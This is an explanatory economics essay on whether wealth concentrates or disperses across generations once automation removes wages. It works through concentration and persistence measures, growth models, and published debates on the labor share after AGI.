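# Does capital ownership concentrate or disperse over generations when labor income disappears?

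## The question and how wealth inequality is measured

Wealth is what a household owns, such as land, houses, company shares and bank deposits, minus what it owes. Income is what it receives over a year, either as wages or as returns on wealth (dividends, interest, rent and profit). Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages, so arguments about inequality have mostly been about pay. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the capital share, meaning the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, has historically moved between 20% and 40% in the developed world.

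In a post-labor economy, wages are a negligible share of income because machines can supply almost everything people buy. Capital's share of income is close to 100%, and what people can buy depends on what they own or on what an owner or a government gives them. No society has lived this way, though small classes within many societies have.

Differences in wealth matter much more for income inequality when labor income disappears. Suppose two households each earn $80,000 in wages and a 5% annual return on their investments, but one has $100,000 invested and the other has $4 million. Their incomes are $85,000 and $280,000, a ratio of a little over three. Without the wages, their incomes are $5,000 and $200,000, a ratio of forty. Returns might well be higher in an economy full of capable machines, which would raise both incomes, but the ratio would still be forty.

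Wages also let people whose parents owned nothing save and buy shares. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or negative wealth because they have borrowed against future pay. If wages disappear, those people lose both their income and the usual means of becoming owners. The subject here is what they and their children would own.

### Concentration and persistence

"Will wealth become more unequal?" combines two questions, one about concentration and one about persistence. Concentration is how unequally people hold wealth at one moment. Persistence is the extent to which the same families stay rich from one generation to the next. Either can be high while the other is low.

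Imagine five families who own 100 machines between them. In the lottery society one family owns 96 machines and the others own one each, but in every generation the state takes all the machines back and draws lots again for the 96. In the steady society the families own 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 machines, and every child inherits exactly what the parents had. (The measures in the last three rows are explained below.)

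| | Lottery society | Steady society |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per family | 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 24, 22, 20, 18, 16 |
| Share of the richest family | 96% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation, parents to children | 0 on average | 1 |
| Intergenerational elasticity | 0 on average | 1 |

Wealth in the lottery society is about as unequal as in the United States, but birth has no effect on it, and over many generations every family averages 20 machines. In the steady society nobody is poor, but families never change position. A policy can easily change concentration without changing persistence, or the reverse. For example, an inheritance tax that paid for a lottery would end persistence but could leave concentration unchanged.

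### Where the question came from

The modern debate starts with the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. His reasons were that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Many economists replied that this was a poor account of the past because capital depends on workers to produce, so as machines accumulate and the number of workers stays fixed, the return on machines falls and wages rise. The argument reopened between 2024 and 2026 with several essays on what happens when machines can produce without workers, in which case, Trammell argues, Piketty would be right.

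There are four competing answers. Ownership could concentrate, because owners who save more or earn higher returns pull away from the rest and nothing offsets their advantage. If everyone's capital grows at roughly the same rate, ownership could instead stay as it was when wages vanished, with concentration constant and families keeping nearly the same relative positions. It could disperse as heirs divide, spend, give away or lose their inheritances and governments tax wealth. Or today's ownership claims might not survive, because whoever holds power after the transition has no need to honor them.

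Optimism about AI and inequality often rests on a different mechanism from any of these, one that works through pay. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a July 2026 speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, describes both hopeful and gloomy scenarios. In the hopeful ones, AI raises the productivity of less experienced workers most and creates jobs nobody has thought of yet. Those gains may be real for the next decade, but they don't help in an economy without pay. On the gloomy side, Barr observes that reinvested returns compound, so people who already own appreciating assets tend to pull away from people who don't. That still applies when labor income disappears.

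### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is a top share, the fraction of all wealth that the richest 1% (or 10%, or 0.1%) hold. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1% share is a record for a Federal Reserve series that goes back to 1989, and that the bottom half of households hold 2.3%. A top share measures only how wealth is split between the top group and everyone else. If all the wealth of the poorest half passed to the middle class, the top 1% share would not change.

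The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It is the average gap in wealth across all pairs of households, including each household paired with itself, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns everything. In the steady society, the average gap is 3.2 machines and the average holding is 20, so the Gini is 3.2/40, or 0.08. In the lottery society, the average gap is 30.4 machines, so the Gini is 0.76.

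Trammell puts the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If capital income became the only income and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The Gini of 0.75 is probably too low. CBS News reported that the top 1% held 31.7% of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, roughly as much as the bottom 90% together. The bottom half has around 2.5%. These shares would give a Gini of about 0.74 even if wealth were equal within each group. It is unequal, especially within the top 1%, so the actual Gini is higher.

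For that upper end economists use the Pareto tail, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Among large fortunes, the number above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size:

number of fortunes above *w* is proportional to *w*^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly fortunes become rarer as they get larger, and a lower α means more inequality. Suppose 32,000 people have more than $100 million. If α is 2, fortunes ten times as large are 100 times as rare, so 320 of these people are billionaires. If α is 1.5, fortunes that large are only about 32 times as rare, so about 1,000 are billionaires.

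Top wealth shares give a rough estimate of the Pareto exponent α. Under a Pareto tail, the richest tenth of the top 1% hold a fraction 10^(−(1−1/α)) of that group's wealth, which is 32% if α is 2 and 46% if α is 1.5. Barr gives the top 0.1% of US households 15% of all wealth, a little under half of what the top 1% hold, so the US α is about 1.5. It seems to be falling. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, using Federal Reserve data, that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%. These growth rates imply that α was nearer 1.6 in 2019.

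### Measuring persistence

Measuring persistence requires data on two generations, which is much harder to get. The intergenerational elasticity is the percentage by which a child's expected wealth is higher when the parent's wealth is 1% higher. If the elasticity is 0.4 and one family is ten times as rich as another, its children can be expected to be about 2.5 times as rich as the other family's children (10^0.4). Its grandchildren can be expected to be about 1.4 times as rich, if grandparents' wealth has no effect except through the parents. With an elasticity of 1, the expected advantage does not shrink from one generation to the next.

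The rank correlation compares parents' and children's positions in the wealth ranking, regardless of how much they own. It is 0 when a parent's rank doesn't help predict the child's, and 1 when the order is identical. With a rank correlation of 0.3, children of parents at the 90th percentile end up at the 62nd on average, because they keep 0.3 of their parents' 40-point lead over the median.

The rank correlation and the elasticity can differ. Suppose three parents own 1, 10 and 100 machines, and their children, in the same order, own 1, 100 and 10,000. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is unchanged, and the elasticity is 2 because the proportional gaps have widened. If the children own 1, 3.2 and 10 machines, the rank correlation is still 1, but the elasticity is 0.5. Only the elasticity reflects these changes in concentration. It is best to have both measures for this question.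 Both equal 1 if ownership is frozen, but if the same dynasties pull ever further ahead, the rank correlation is near 1 and the elasticity is above 1.

The elasticity also relies on logarithms, which are undefined for zero or negative wealth, so researchers must drop or adjust the data for a large part of the population. The rank correlation barely reflects wealth differences at the very top, where a single percentile includes both a successful dentist and the founder of a technology giant.

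### What changes a fortune between generations

A couple owns $10 million, which earns 5% a year after inflation. Each year they spend 2% of the fortune, pay 1% in taxes and reinvest the remaining 2%. After thirty years they have $18.1 million. If they have two children, each inherits about $9 million.

Whether the family has slipped depends on the marriages. If each child marries someone with an equal inheritance, each new couple again has $18.1 million, and if average wealth in the economy also grew at 2% a year the family stands exactly where it did. A child who marries someone with nothing has dropped to half the parents' relative position. The economist Frank Cowell (2026), in *Demographic Change and Intergenerational Wealth Transmission*, describes bequests and gifts as forces that divide wealth and marriage as a force that unites it. In a simple version of Cowell's model, where like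 marries like, the wealth of heirs rich enough not to work follows

child's wealth = (2β / *k*) × parent's wealth

where *k* is the number of children and β combines the return on capital with the weight parents put on leaving a bequest. An only child gets twice what one of two siblings would, and four siblings get half as much each. People with small inheritances also have earnings, which add to their wealth whatever their parents left. In a post-labor economy that addition is gone, and everyone is on the formula for the idle rich, including those for whom the parent's wealth is zero.

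Small differences in returns compound into large differences in wealth. At 7% instead of 5%, with the same spending and taxes, the $10 million grows to $32.4 million in thirty years. After ninety years, the fortune earning 7%, whether through luck or better advice, is nearly six times the size of the other. Cutting annual spending by two percentage points of wealth has the same effect as earning the extra two points. A 40% tax on the whole estate once every thirty years is equivalent to losing about 1.7 points of return every year.

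Gifts to children during life are early inheritance, and may escape taxes that apply at death. Gifts to charity take wealth out of the family. The effect of a shock depends heavily on whom it hits. A crash that halves every fortune changes neither concentration nor the ranking of families, but bankruptcies and lawsuits that hit families one at a time change the ranking.

### Who owns American companies now

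If machines take over production, the asset to watch is ownership of the firms that own them. The best regular figures for the United States come from the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which combine quarterly national totals with a detailed household survey conducted every three years. Their corporate equities category covers both listed and privately held corporations.

In the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, and the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). An older figure of about 54% for the top 1% in 2023 still circulates. In March 2024 the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it distributed shares among households, which is probably why its *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual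 Fund Shares* later gave 49.5% for the end of 2023. The Federal Reserve put the bottom half's share at 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but in an earlier version of the data, so the two figures don't show that poorer households sold half their shares in three months.

The upper middle's portion of shares has fallen over a longer period. In the Federal Reserve series, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles held 17.2% of shares in 1989, a peak of 21.2% in 2002, and 11.6% in early 2026. The bottom half then held 1.1% in the same version of the series, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

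Stock ownership looks more widespread when measured by the number of owners than by the dollars they hold. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) summarizes the stock results of the latest household survey, which the Federal Reserve presents in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). It reports that 56% of families own some stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022, and that 19% own shares directly. Among direct owners, the median holding is $30,000 and the average is $524,300, so most of the money is in a few very large portfolios. The quarterly accounts put workplace pension accounts in a separate category, and including them would make the middle's position look somewhat better than the 11.6% suggests. Stocks as a whole made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record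 share of American wealth* (2026).

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. As Trammell points out, a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy, so its owner has little claim on the growth that automation would bring. The share of US corporate capital in firms not listed on any stock exchange has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. These firms include many of the young AI companies, and ordinary savers can rarely buy into them.

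## Growth models with wages and without them

Whether shareholdings as concentrated as America's would stay that way depends on how fast each family's wealth grows compared with everyone else's. The standard model for studying this is one that the economist Joseph Stiglitz published in *Econometrica* in 1969. Stiglitz took the textbook growth model, in which capital and labor together produce output, and divided the population into families that own different amounts of capital but earn the same wage, receive the same return on capital and save the same fraction of their income.

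### With wages

Call family *i*'s wealth per head *k_i*. In each year it changes by

change in *k_i* = *s*(*w* + *r k_i*) − *n k_i*

where *s* is the saving rate, *w* the wage, *r* the return on capital and *n* the rate of population growth. The first term is what the family saves out of its wages and returns. The second is dilution: if the number of heirs grows by 1% a year, wealth per head falls by 1% unless saving makes up for it. Dividing by *k_i* gives the growth rate:

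growth rate of *k_i* = *sw*/*k_i* + *sr* − *n*

Only the term *sw*/*k_i* differs between families, and it is larger for those with less wealth. Saving $16,000 out of wages adds 16% to wealth of $100,000 and 0.4% to wealth of $4 million. So as long as the wage is above zero, the ratio of rich families' wealth to poor families' wealth shrinks.

Suppose again that two households each earn $80,000 in wages and a 5% return, one with $100,000 invested and the other with $4 million. Both save 20% of their income, and *n* is 3%. (That is high for population growth, but reasonable if *n* also covers growth in average pay, which a family's wealth must match to keep its relative position.) In the first year the poorer household saves $17,000 and loses $3,000 to dilution, so its wealth rises 14%. The richer one saves $56,000 and loses $120,000, so its wealth falls 1.6%. Both move toward the same level,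 *sw*/(*n* − *sr*), or $800,000, and the gap between them halves about every 35 years.

Real fortunes have never converged like this. One reason is that people don't all earn the same wage. Dalgaard's *The World Distribution of Wealth and the Solow Model* (2005) reworks Stiglitz's model for a world of many countries. It finds that if the countries differ in productivity, wealth stays unequal across them in the long run. Differences in luck, patience and family size also matter.

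Dalgaard also shows that the absolute gap between families (as opposed to the ratio) widens when *sr* is greater than *n*. This can go on for a long time while capital is scarce and returns are high, so inequality may rise before it falls. The widening stops in a mature economy, where total saving just offsets dilution. Part of that saving comes out of wages, so the part that comes out of returns, *sr*, must be less than *n*.

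### Without wages

When *w* is zero, every family's wealth per head grows at the same rate, *sr* − *n*. A family forty times as rich as another stays forty times as rich, and the intergenerational elasticity is exactly 1.

This changes as soon as families differ in what they save or earn. The ratio between a rich family R and a poor family P then grows at

*s*_R *r*_R − *s*_P *r*_P

Suppose a rich family and a poor family both earn a 10% return, but the rich family saves 80% of its income and the poor one 60%. Their fortunes grow at 8% and 6% a year, so the ratio between them doubles in about 35 years. If the return is 50%, the same saving rates give growth of 40% and 30%, and the ratio doubles in about 7 years. Faster growth makes both families richer, but it also makes the difference in saving matter much sooner.

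| How many times as rich the rich family is | At the start | After 35 years | After 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wages, equal saving and returns | 40 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| No wages, equal saving and returns | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No wages, 10% return, saving 80% against 60% | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| No wages, 50% return, saving 80% against 60% | 40 | 1,300 | 44,000 |

The poor family may save more than the rich one. If the poor family in the example saved 80% and the rich one 60%, the poor family would catch up after 184 years at a 10% return, or after 37 years at 50%. Lasting differences in saving therefore eventually concentrate wealth among the thriftiest families, who may not be the richest today.

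In practice, families with very little income find it hard to save. Suppose every family spends $24,000 a year plus 40% of its income. At a 10% return, a family with $400,000 in capital and no wages receives $40,000 a year and spends all of it. Families with less spend down their capital until nothing is left, while families with more see theirs grow. In a wage economy, pay covers the minimum spending, so this trap is much rarer. Cheaper necessities would lower the $400,000 threshold.

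An equal cash payment to everyone would take the wage's place in the equation, and people who saved some of it would start to catch up. For this to continue, the payment would have to grow along with the fortunes, because a fixed $50,000 is 5% of a $1 million fortune but only 0.005% of a $1 billion one.

### What happens to *r* and *g*

Piketty's best-known claim is that wealth concentrates when *r*, the return on capital, exceeds *g*, the growth rate of the economy. This is informative when the two have separate causes, as they do in an economy where growth comes from population and technology. In a capital-only growth model they don't. All income is the return on capital, and the economy grows by whatever part of that return the owners reinvest. If *S* is the average saving rate, weighted by wealth, then

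*g* = *S r*

As long as owners consume anything, *S* is below 1 and *r* is above *g* by construction, so the inequality no longer indicates who is gaining.

The gap between *r* and *g* can even be larger when the distribution is stable than when wealth is concentrating. If every family earns a 10% return and saves 60% of it, growth is 6% and *r* exceeds *g* by four points, yet the distribution never changes. If instead one family owns 40 machines and saves 80%, while another owns one machine and saves 60%, growth is just under 8%. The gap has halved, but the small owner's share shrinks every year. A family's share grows only if its own saving rate times its own return is above *g*, which is the average of that product across all owners, weighted by the capital they own.

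### The argument that ranks freeze

If returns and saving are equal, today's ranking of families becomes permanent. The best-known version of this worry is in L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all human work. The essay starts from the premise that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent, because exceptional ability is scarce and hard for rich people to recognize, and many of the people who have it would rather work on their own projects. Talented outsiders can therefore beat rich incumbents who lack talent. With AGI, however, an investor can rent as many copies of a brilliant AI as the budget allows, and a venture fund might run hundreds of AI-staffed start-ups without finding any human founders, so whoever holds substantial capital at that point keeps the advantage for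 good.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander argues that everyone will earn the same return on their investments because everyone will have roughly equally good AI advisers. All existing fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would barely change.

The argument is incomplete because families must earn equal returns and also reinvest the same fraction of what they earn, and good investment advice does not make people spend alike. One of Alexander's own counterexamples depends on this difference in spending. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbor who had spent it all would have only the next $50,000.

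The freeze also applies to the distribution at the end of the transition, which might be very different from today's. Alexander expects that shares in AI companies could rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else before the ranking becomes fixed.

### Four conditions for stable inequality

Trammell and Patel, who expect concentration to increase, are more explicit about the conditions for a freeze. They argue that after full automation, income inequality would stabilize if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient would then be very high, perhaps 0.95. Holding taxes and shocks fixed, they argue that equal saving and equal returns are both unlikely.

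Economists disagree about why the rich save more than the poor, but Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on the reason. If some people persistently save more than others, they will eventually be among the richest, and the gap between their incomes and everyone else's will keep growing. Piketty's critics relied on falling returns to capital and rising wages to limit this gap, but that correction disappears when workers are no longer needed.

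Returns would differ because some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can spread. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly while they are still private, and the gains go to founders, early employees and the investors who were able to buy in. Founders' gains now weaken the dominance of old fortunes by creating new ones in other families. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns and bequeaths. Large investors would keep their privileged access. It might even grow, because firms list on the stock market to reach a wide pool of buyers and would have little reason to do so if ordinary buyers owned almost nothing.

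They also think AI could reduce concentration by making private firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool. The outcome depends on whether financial technology improves faster than the advantages of size grow. Even a modest remaining gap in returns would matter at high growth rates. If everyone saves 80% and the rich earn 11% while the poor earn 10%, the ratio of their wealth doubles in about 87 years. If the returns are 55% and 50%, it doubles in 17 years.

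Workers now use their pay to buy the assets that retirees sell. Without wages, this trade between generations would also end, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Poor countries would lose a way to catch up, since they have done so by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If workers are no longer needed, Trammell and Patel expect national incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to what each country owned at the start.

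Critics have mostly challenged the premises. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the conclusion follows by basic math if humans keep owning the capital and property rights hold at any scale, but he doubts both assumptions. Economists have been more inclined to doubt that wages will become negligible.

### Can labor's share of income fall to zero?

The answer depends first on how easily machines replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If σ is constant, then

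capital income / labor income is proportional to (capital / labor)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, capital and labor are gross complements, the exponent is negative, and capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes and capital's share rises. Suppose capital earns a third of income today and capital per worker rises a hundredfold. Capital's share then falls to 0.5% if σ is 0.5, but rises to 56% if σ is 1.25 and to 83% if σ is 2.

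Most of the historical evidence puts σ below 1, whereas Piketty's argument requires it to be above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, Rognlie (2014) argued that Piketty's case was weaker still after allowing for depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. Suppose machines return 10% before depreciation and 5% after it. If accumulation cuts the gross return to 9%, a fall of a tenth, the net return falls to 4%, a fall of a fifth. Owners' net income is therefore much more sensitive to diminishing returns than the usual estimates of σ suggest. Rognlie (2016) also found that the long-run rise in capital's net share of income in large rich countries came entirely from housing.

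This is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past. It is much weaker evidence about a post-labor economy, because all these estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. Economists rely on theory to study an economy without that need. In a model by Restrepo (2025), AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. The economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output becomes proportional to computing power plus labor. The labor share falls toward zero, but wages do not, because they settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

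In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, Brian Albrecht calls the zero-labor endpoint a knife-edge. He sees only two ways to reach it. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people (σ is infinite), leaving no task at which humans have a comparative advantage, or σ is finite but above 1 and capital accumulates without limit. Albrecht notes that Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, reached much the same conclusion. Krier's related point is that people keep a role as long as a human working with an AI does slightly better than the AI alone.

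Albrecht overstates the effect of perfect substitution by describing labor as worthless regardless of how much capital exists. In Restrepo's model, a worker is still worth what the replacement costs, and labor's share disappears only because the machines become so numerous. That result also depends on capital accumulation, which is the subject of Albrecht's best objections.

One of them concerns depreciation. People will keep adding capital only if it earns enough to cover their impatience, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year, plus whatever value it loses. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, new capital has to keep returning more than 33% a year forever, however much capital already exists. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might level off at 70% or 80%. Owners also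 have to reinvest enough to replace what wears out. If a year's output is worth 40% of the capital stock and 30% of the stock wears out, they must reinvest three-quarters of output to keep the stock from shrinking.

A 33% hurdle is less demanding than it sounds, since a robot factory clears it by earning back its cost in about three years. Most of the 30% depreciation is obsolescence. Chips lose value because newer ones are cheaper for the same work, so each dollar of savings buys more of them, a benefit that Albrecht's calculation leaves out. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 20 cents a year, and machines get 25% cheaper every year. A dollar invested next year produces 27 cents a year, and a dollar invested the year after produces 36 cents, which clears the hurdle if the work each machine does keeps its value.

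The main disagreement is over whether capital would keep earning a large share of income as machines become abundant. Albrecht points out that consumers may pay very little for the trillionth semiconductor even if it computes as well as the first. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reproduces a thought experiment in which the economist Garett Jones takes this idea to its extreme. If machines replace people perfectly and become astronomically abundant, perhaps capital becomes as free as air and its share of income goes to zero. Jones meant this as a reductio, not a forecast. Income has to go to somebody, so if machines are free and people are unnecessary, it goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce.

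Land and energy are the most obvious constraints that could bring back diminishing returns, and Albrecht lists land as one. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources now earn around 5% of world income, a share that shows few signs of rising, though they expect it to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually cover the planet. But a shortage of land wouldn't restore labor income, because it would lower the rent on machines and with it the wage of anyone a machine could replace. Land rent, like profit, also goes to people in proportion to what they own, so it wouldn't narrow the wealth gaps between families the way a common wage does. It might change families' relative positions a little, since Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

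### How low is low enough

The equalizing effect of wages on wealth weakens gradually as their share of income falls. Whether the labor share is exactly zero therefore matters little for the distribution of wealth, though Albrecht may well be right that this is a knife-edge case.

Stiglitz's equation shows how gradually. In a mature economy total saving equals dilution, so *s*(*w* + *rk*) = *nk* for the average family. It follows that *sr* is *n* times the capital share. The gap between two families who save alike closes at *n* − *sr*, which is *n* times the labor share. A family outgrows the economy indefinitely if its own saving rate times its own return is greater than *n*, and to manage that it must beat the average by a factor of one divided by the capital share. With *n* at 3% a year:

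| Capital share | Years for a wealth gap between equal savers to halve | How far a family must beat average saving × return to pull away forever |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35 | 3 times the average |
| 80% | 116 | 1.25 times |
| 95% | 462 | 1.05 times |
| 100% | Never | Any amount |

When capital earns a third of income, a family has to save at three times the average rate, or earn three times the average return, before wages stop pulling its wealth back toward the average. When capital earns 80% of income, the top of the range Albrecht considers plausible, saving 25% of income where others save 20% is enough, and differences of that size between households are common. If *n* is only 1%, the halving times are three times as long.

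The two economists who host the podcast Empiricrafting discussed Restrepo's result. One gave a better than 90% chance to a large fall in the labor share, but less than 10% to a share of about zero within a century. On the table's numbers, a large fall would cause most of the harm that a fall to zero would.

Higher wages would not necessarily narrow the wealth gaps between families either. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) show that wages can rise while labor's share falls. Based on data from the United States and eleven other countries, they think further declines in the share are more likely to raise wages than lower them. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Jones (2026) argues that workers could gain from falling prices and from bottleneck tasks that still need people, but only if machines vastly outperform workers. Both outcomes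 would be very good for living standards. But the term that draws families' wealth together is *sw*/*k*, which falls by four-fifths if wages double while average wealth grows tenfold.

### Work that only people can sell

The most serious argument for a lasting labor share is that people may want some things from other people, whatever machines can do. Zero demand for labor seems very unlikely because it would mean, as Albrecht explains in an essay excerpted in Free Market Alternative's *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), that no dollar anyone spends goes to a worker at any point in the supply chain.

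In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes the most developed case that labor will keep a substantial share of income, even if that share falls. As incomes rise, people spend a smaller share of their money on things that have become cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Imas expects spending to shift similarly toward a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, therapists, craftspeople and performers, whose presence is part of what customers pay for. In experiments with art prints, buyers valued a human-made print 44% more when it was exclusive, but an AI-made print only 21% more.

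A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell alone, imagines people whose satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* is

10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Suppose machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human services, nobody needs the services, and their supply is fixed at 1. Labor then earns 12% of income when there are 2 units of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are 5, and 99% when there are 10. At 10 units, people have had their fill of machine-made goods, so they spend nearly all their income on human services, which are still scarce.

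Trammell nonetheless concludes that the labor share will probably fall toward zero in the long run. Beaches, historical artifacts and patented products will stay scarce, as human attention will. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons and legal services, keep their value because people want more of them than their rivals have. Human services also take up the customer's time, and spending an hour at a mediocre concert means giving up more as the alternatives improve. Trammell observes that some people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. And satisfaction from machine-made goods can keep rising if machines keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now, even though nobody else can make it, because other companies kept inventing sodas.

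The soda comparison is suggestive at best, since people may care more about who is singing than about what is in the can. American spending data are better evidence. Trammell cites work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which Imas also relies on, showing that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Yet the labor share fell as the country got richer, because new uses for capital more than offset the shift in spending. That happened while machines still needed people for most tasks, so I wouldn't expect the labor share to rise when they no longer do.

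It also matters who would earn the remaining wages. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labor share well above zero while typical wages shrank to almost nothing as a fraction of the economy. Stiglitz's families converge because they all receive the same wage, *w*. A relational sector of nurses, teachers and childcare workers would come reasonably close to paying equal wages. If the money went to star singers and athletes instead, *w* would be about zero for nearly every other family, even if the national labor share stayed well above zero.

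## Models of luck, patience and family size

Ownership shares stay fixed only if families have equal luck as well as equal saving and equal average returns. If each family's returns vary at random, ownership concentrates even when all families save equally and get equally good investment advice.

### What chance does alone

Suppose 1,024 families own the same amount, and once a decade each makes a fair bet that raises its wealth by half or cuts it by half. The average stays the same. After ten bets, about one family has won every time and owns 58 times the average, or 5.6% of all wealth. A family with five wins and five losses, the most common result, has 24% of the average, because a win and a loss together leave it with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of its earlier wealth.

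Yearly returns work the same way. Each return multiplies wealth, so the logarithms of the returns add up, as Benhabib and Bisin explain in *Skewed Wealth Distributions* (2016), a survey of these models. After *T* years the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve whose variance is *T* times that of a single year, so the distribution never settles. If everyone starts equal, then

top 1% share = Φ(σ√*T* − 2.33)

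where σ is the yearly volatility of a family's wealth relative to the average, and Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. With σ at 15%:

| Years since perfect equality | Top 1% share | Median wealth as a share of the average | Rank correlation with wealth 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 75% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 20% | 32% | 0.87 |
| 200 | 42% | 11% | 0.93 |
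| 400 | 75% | 1% | 0.96 |

The top 1% share of wealth would reach today's American level after about 155 years. As wealth concentrates, families also become more likely to keep their rank. Early on, the gaps between families are small, and one good decade can move a family past many others. Later the gaps are so wide that the same luck rarely closes them.

The assumed 15% volatility is close to that of individual house prices, which is 14–15% a year in studies cited by Benhabib and Bisin. Returns on private businesses vary more. In a 1989 survey, a quarter of owners earned nothing or less, while another quarter earned over 18.6%. Returns on total wealth vary less, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points across households in Norway in 2013. If all of that variation were independent luck, the changes the table shows in its first century would take about 1,400 years.

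Luck is not all independent from year to year, because the same households tend to keep doing well. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that annual returns have a spread of 5 percentage points between households and that 92% of a household's advantage carries over to the following year. Over long periods, this would make fortunes diverge as much as independent luck with a spread of 24 points a year. If all households started with equal wealth, the top 1% would own about half of it after a century.

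Luck might matter less in a post-labor economy. Three-quarters of American private business equity belongs to households that have at least half their net worth in it, partly because outside investors want the person running a firm to have a lot to lose. An AI manager wouldn't need that incentive, so owners could diversify. If every family held the same fund of all the world's companies, random differences in returns would disappear and the distribution of wealth would freeze again.

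Chance would also stop concentrating wealth if larger fortunes earned lower returns, as the economist Michał Kalecki proposed in 1945. Benhabib and Bisin think this contradicts the data, since the largest fortunes in Norway and Sweden earn higher returns. Wealth concentrates further when richer people have an edge. In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), people trade at random and the richer trader has slightly better odds. If that edge is large enough relative to the tax rate, a single owner's share of all wealth rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at a point that depends only on the ratio of the edge to the tax rate.

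### How wages keep the tail stable

Actual wealth distributions have Pareto tails whose exponents change slowly, so something must counteract chance. In the standard explanation, a random return multiplies a family's wealth each year, and the family adds what it saves from wages. If the typical fortune shrinks relative to the economy but a lucky one can grow, wages keep lifting families off the bottom while luck carries a few to the top. The result is a stable distribution with a Pareto tail. Benhabib, Bisin and Shenghao Zhu proved this in 2011 for families whose members live finite lives and leave bequests.

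For the rich, savings from wages are negligible, so the exponent depends only on how fast large fortunes lose ground and how volatile they are:

α = 1 + 2δ/σ²

Here δ is the rate at which large fortunes shrink, on average, relative to average wealth. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, points out that the economy itself determines this rate. In his model δ is *n* − *sr*, which in the long run equals *n* times the labor share. So as labor's share of income falls to zero, δ does too, and α falls to 1, at which point the top 1% own everything. With *n* at 3% a year, as before:

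| Capital share | Top 1% share, independent luck of 15% a year | Top 1% share, persistent return differences |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 46% |
| 95% | 58% | 80% |
| 100% | Rises toward 100% | Rises toward 100% |

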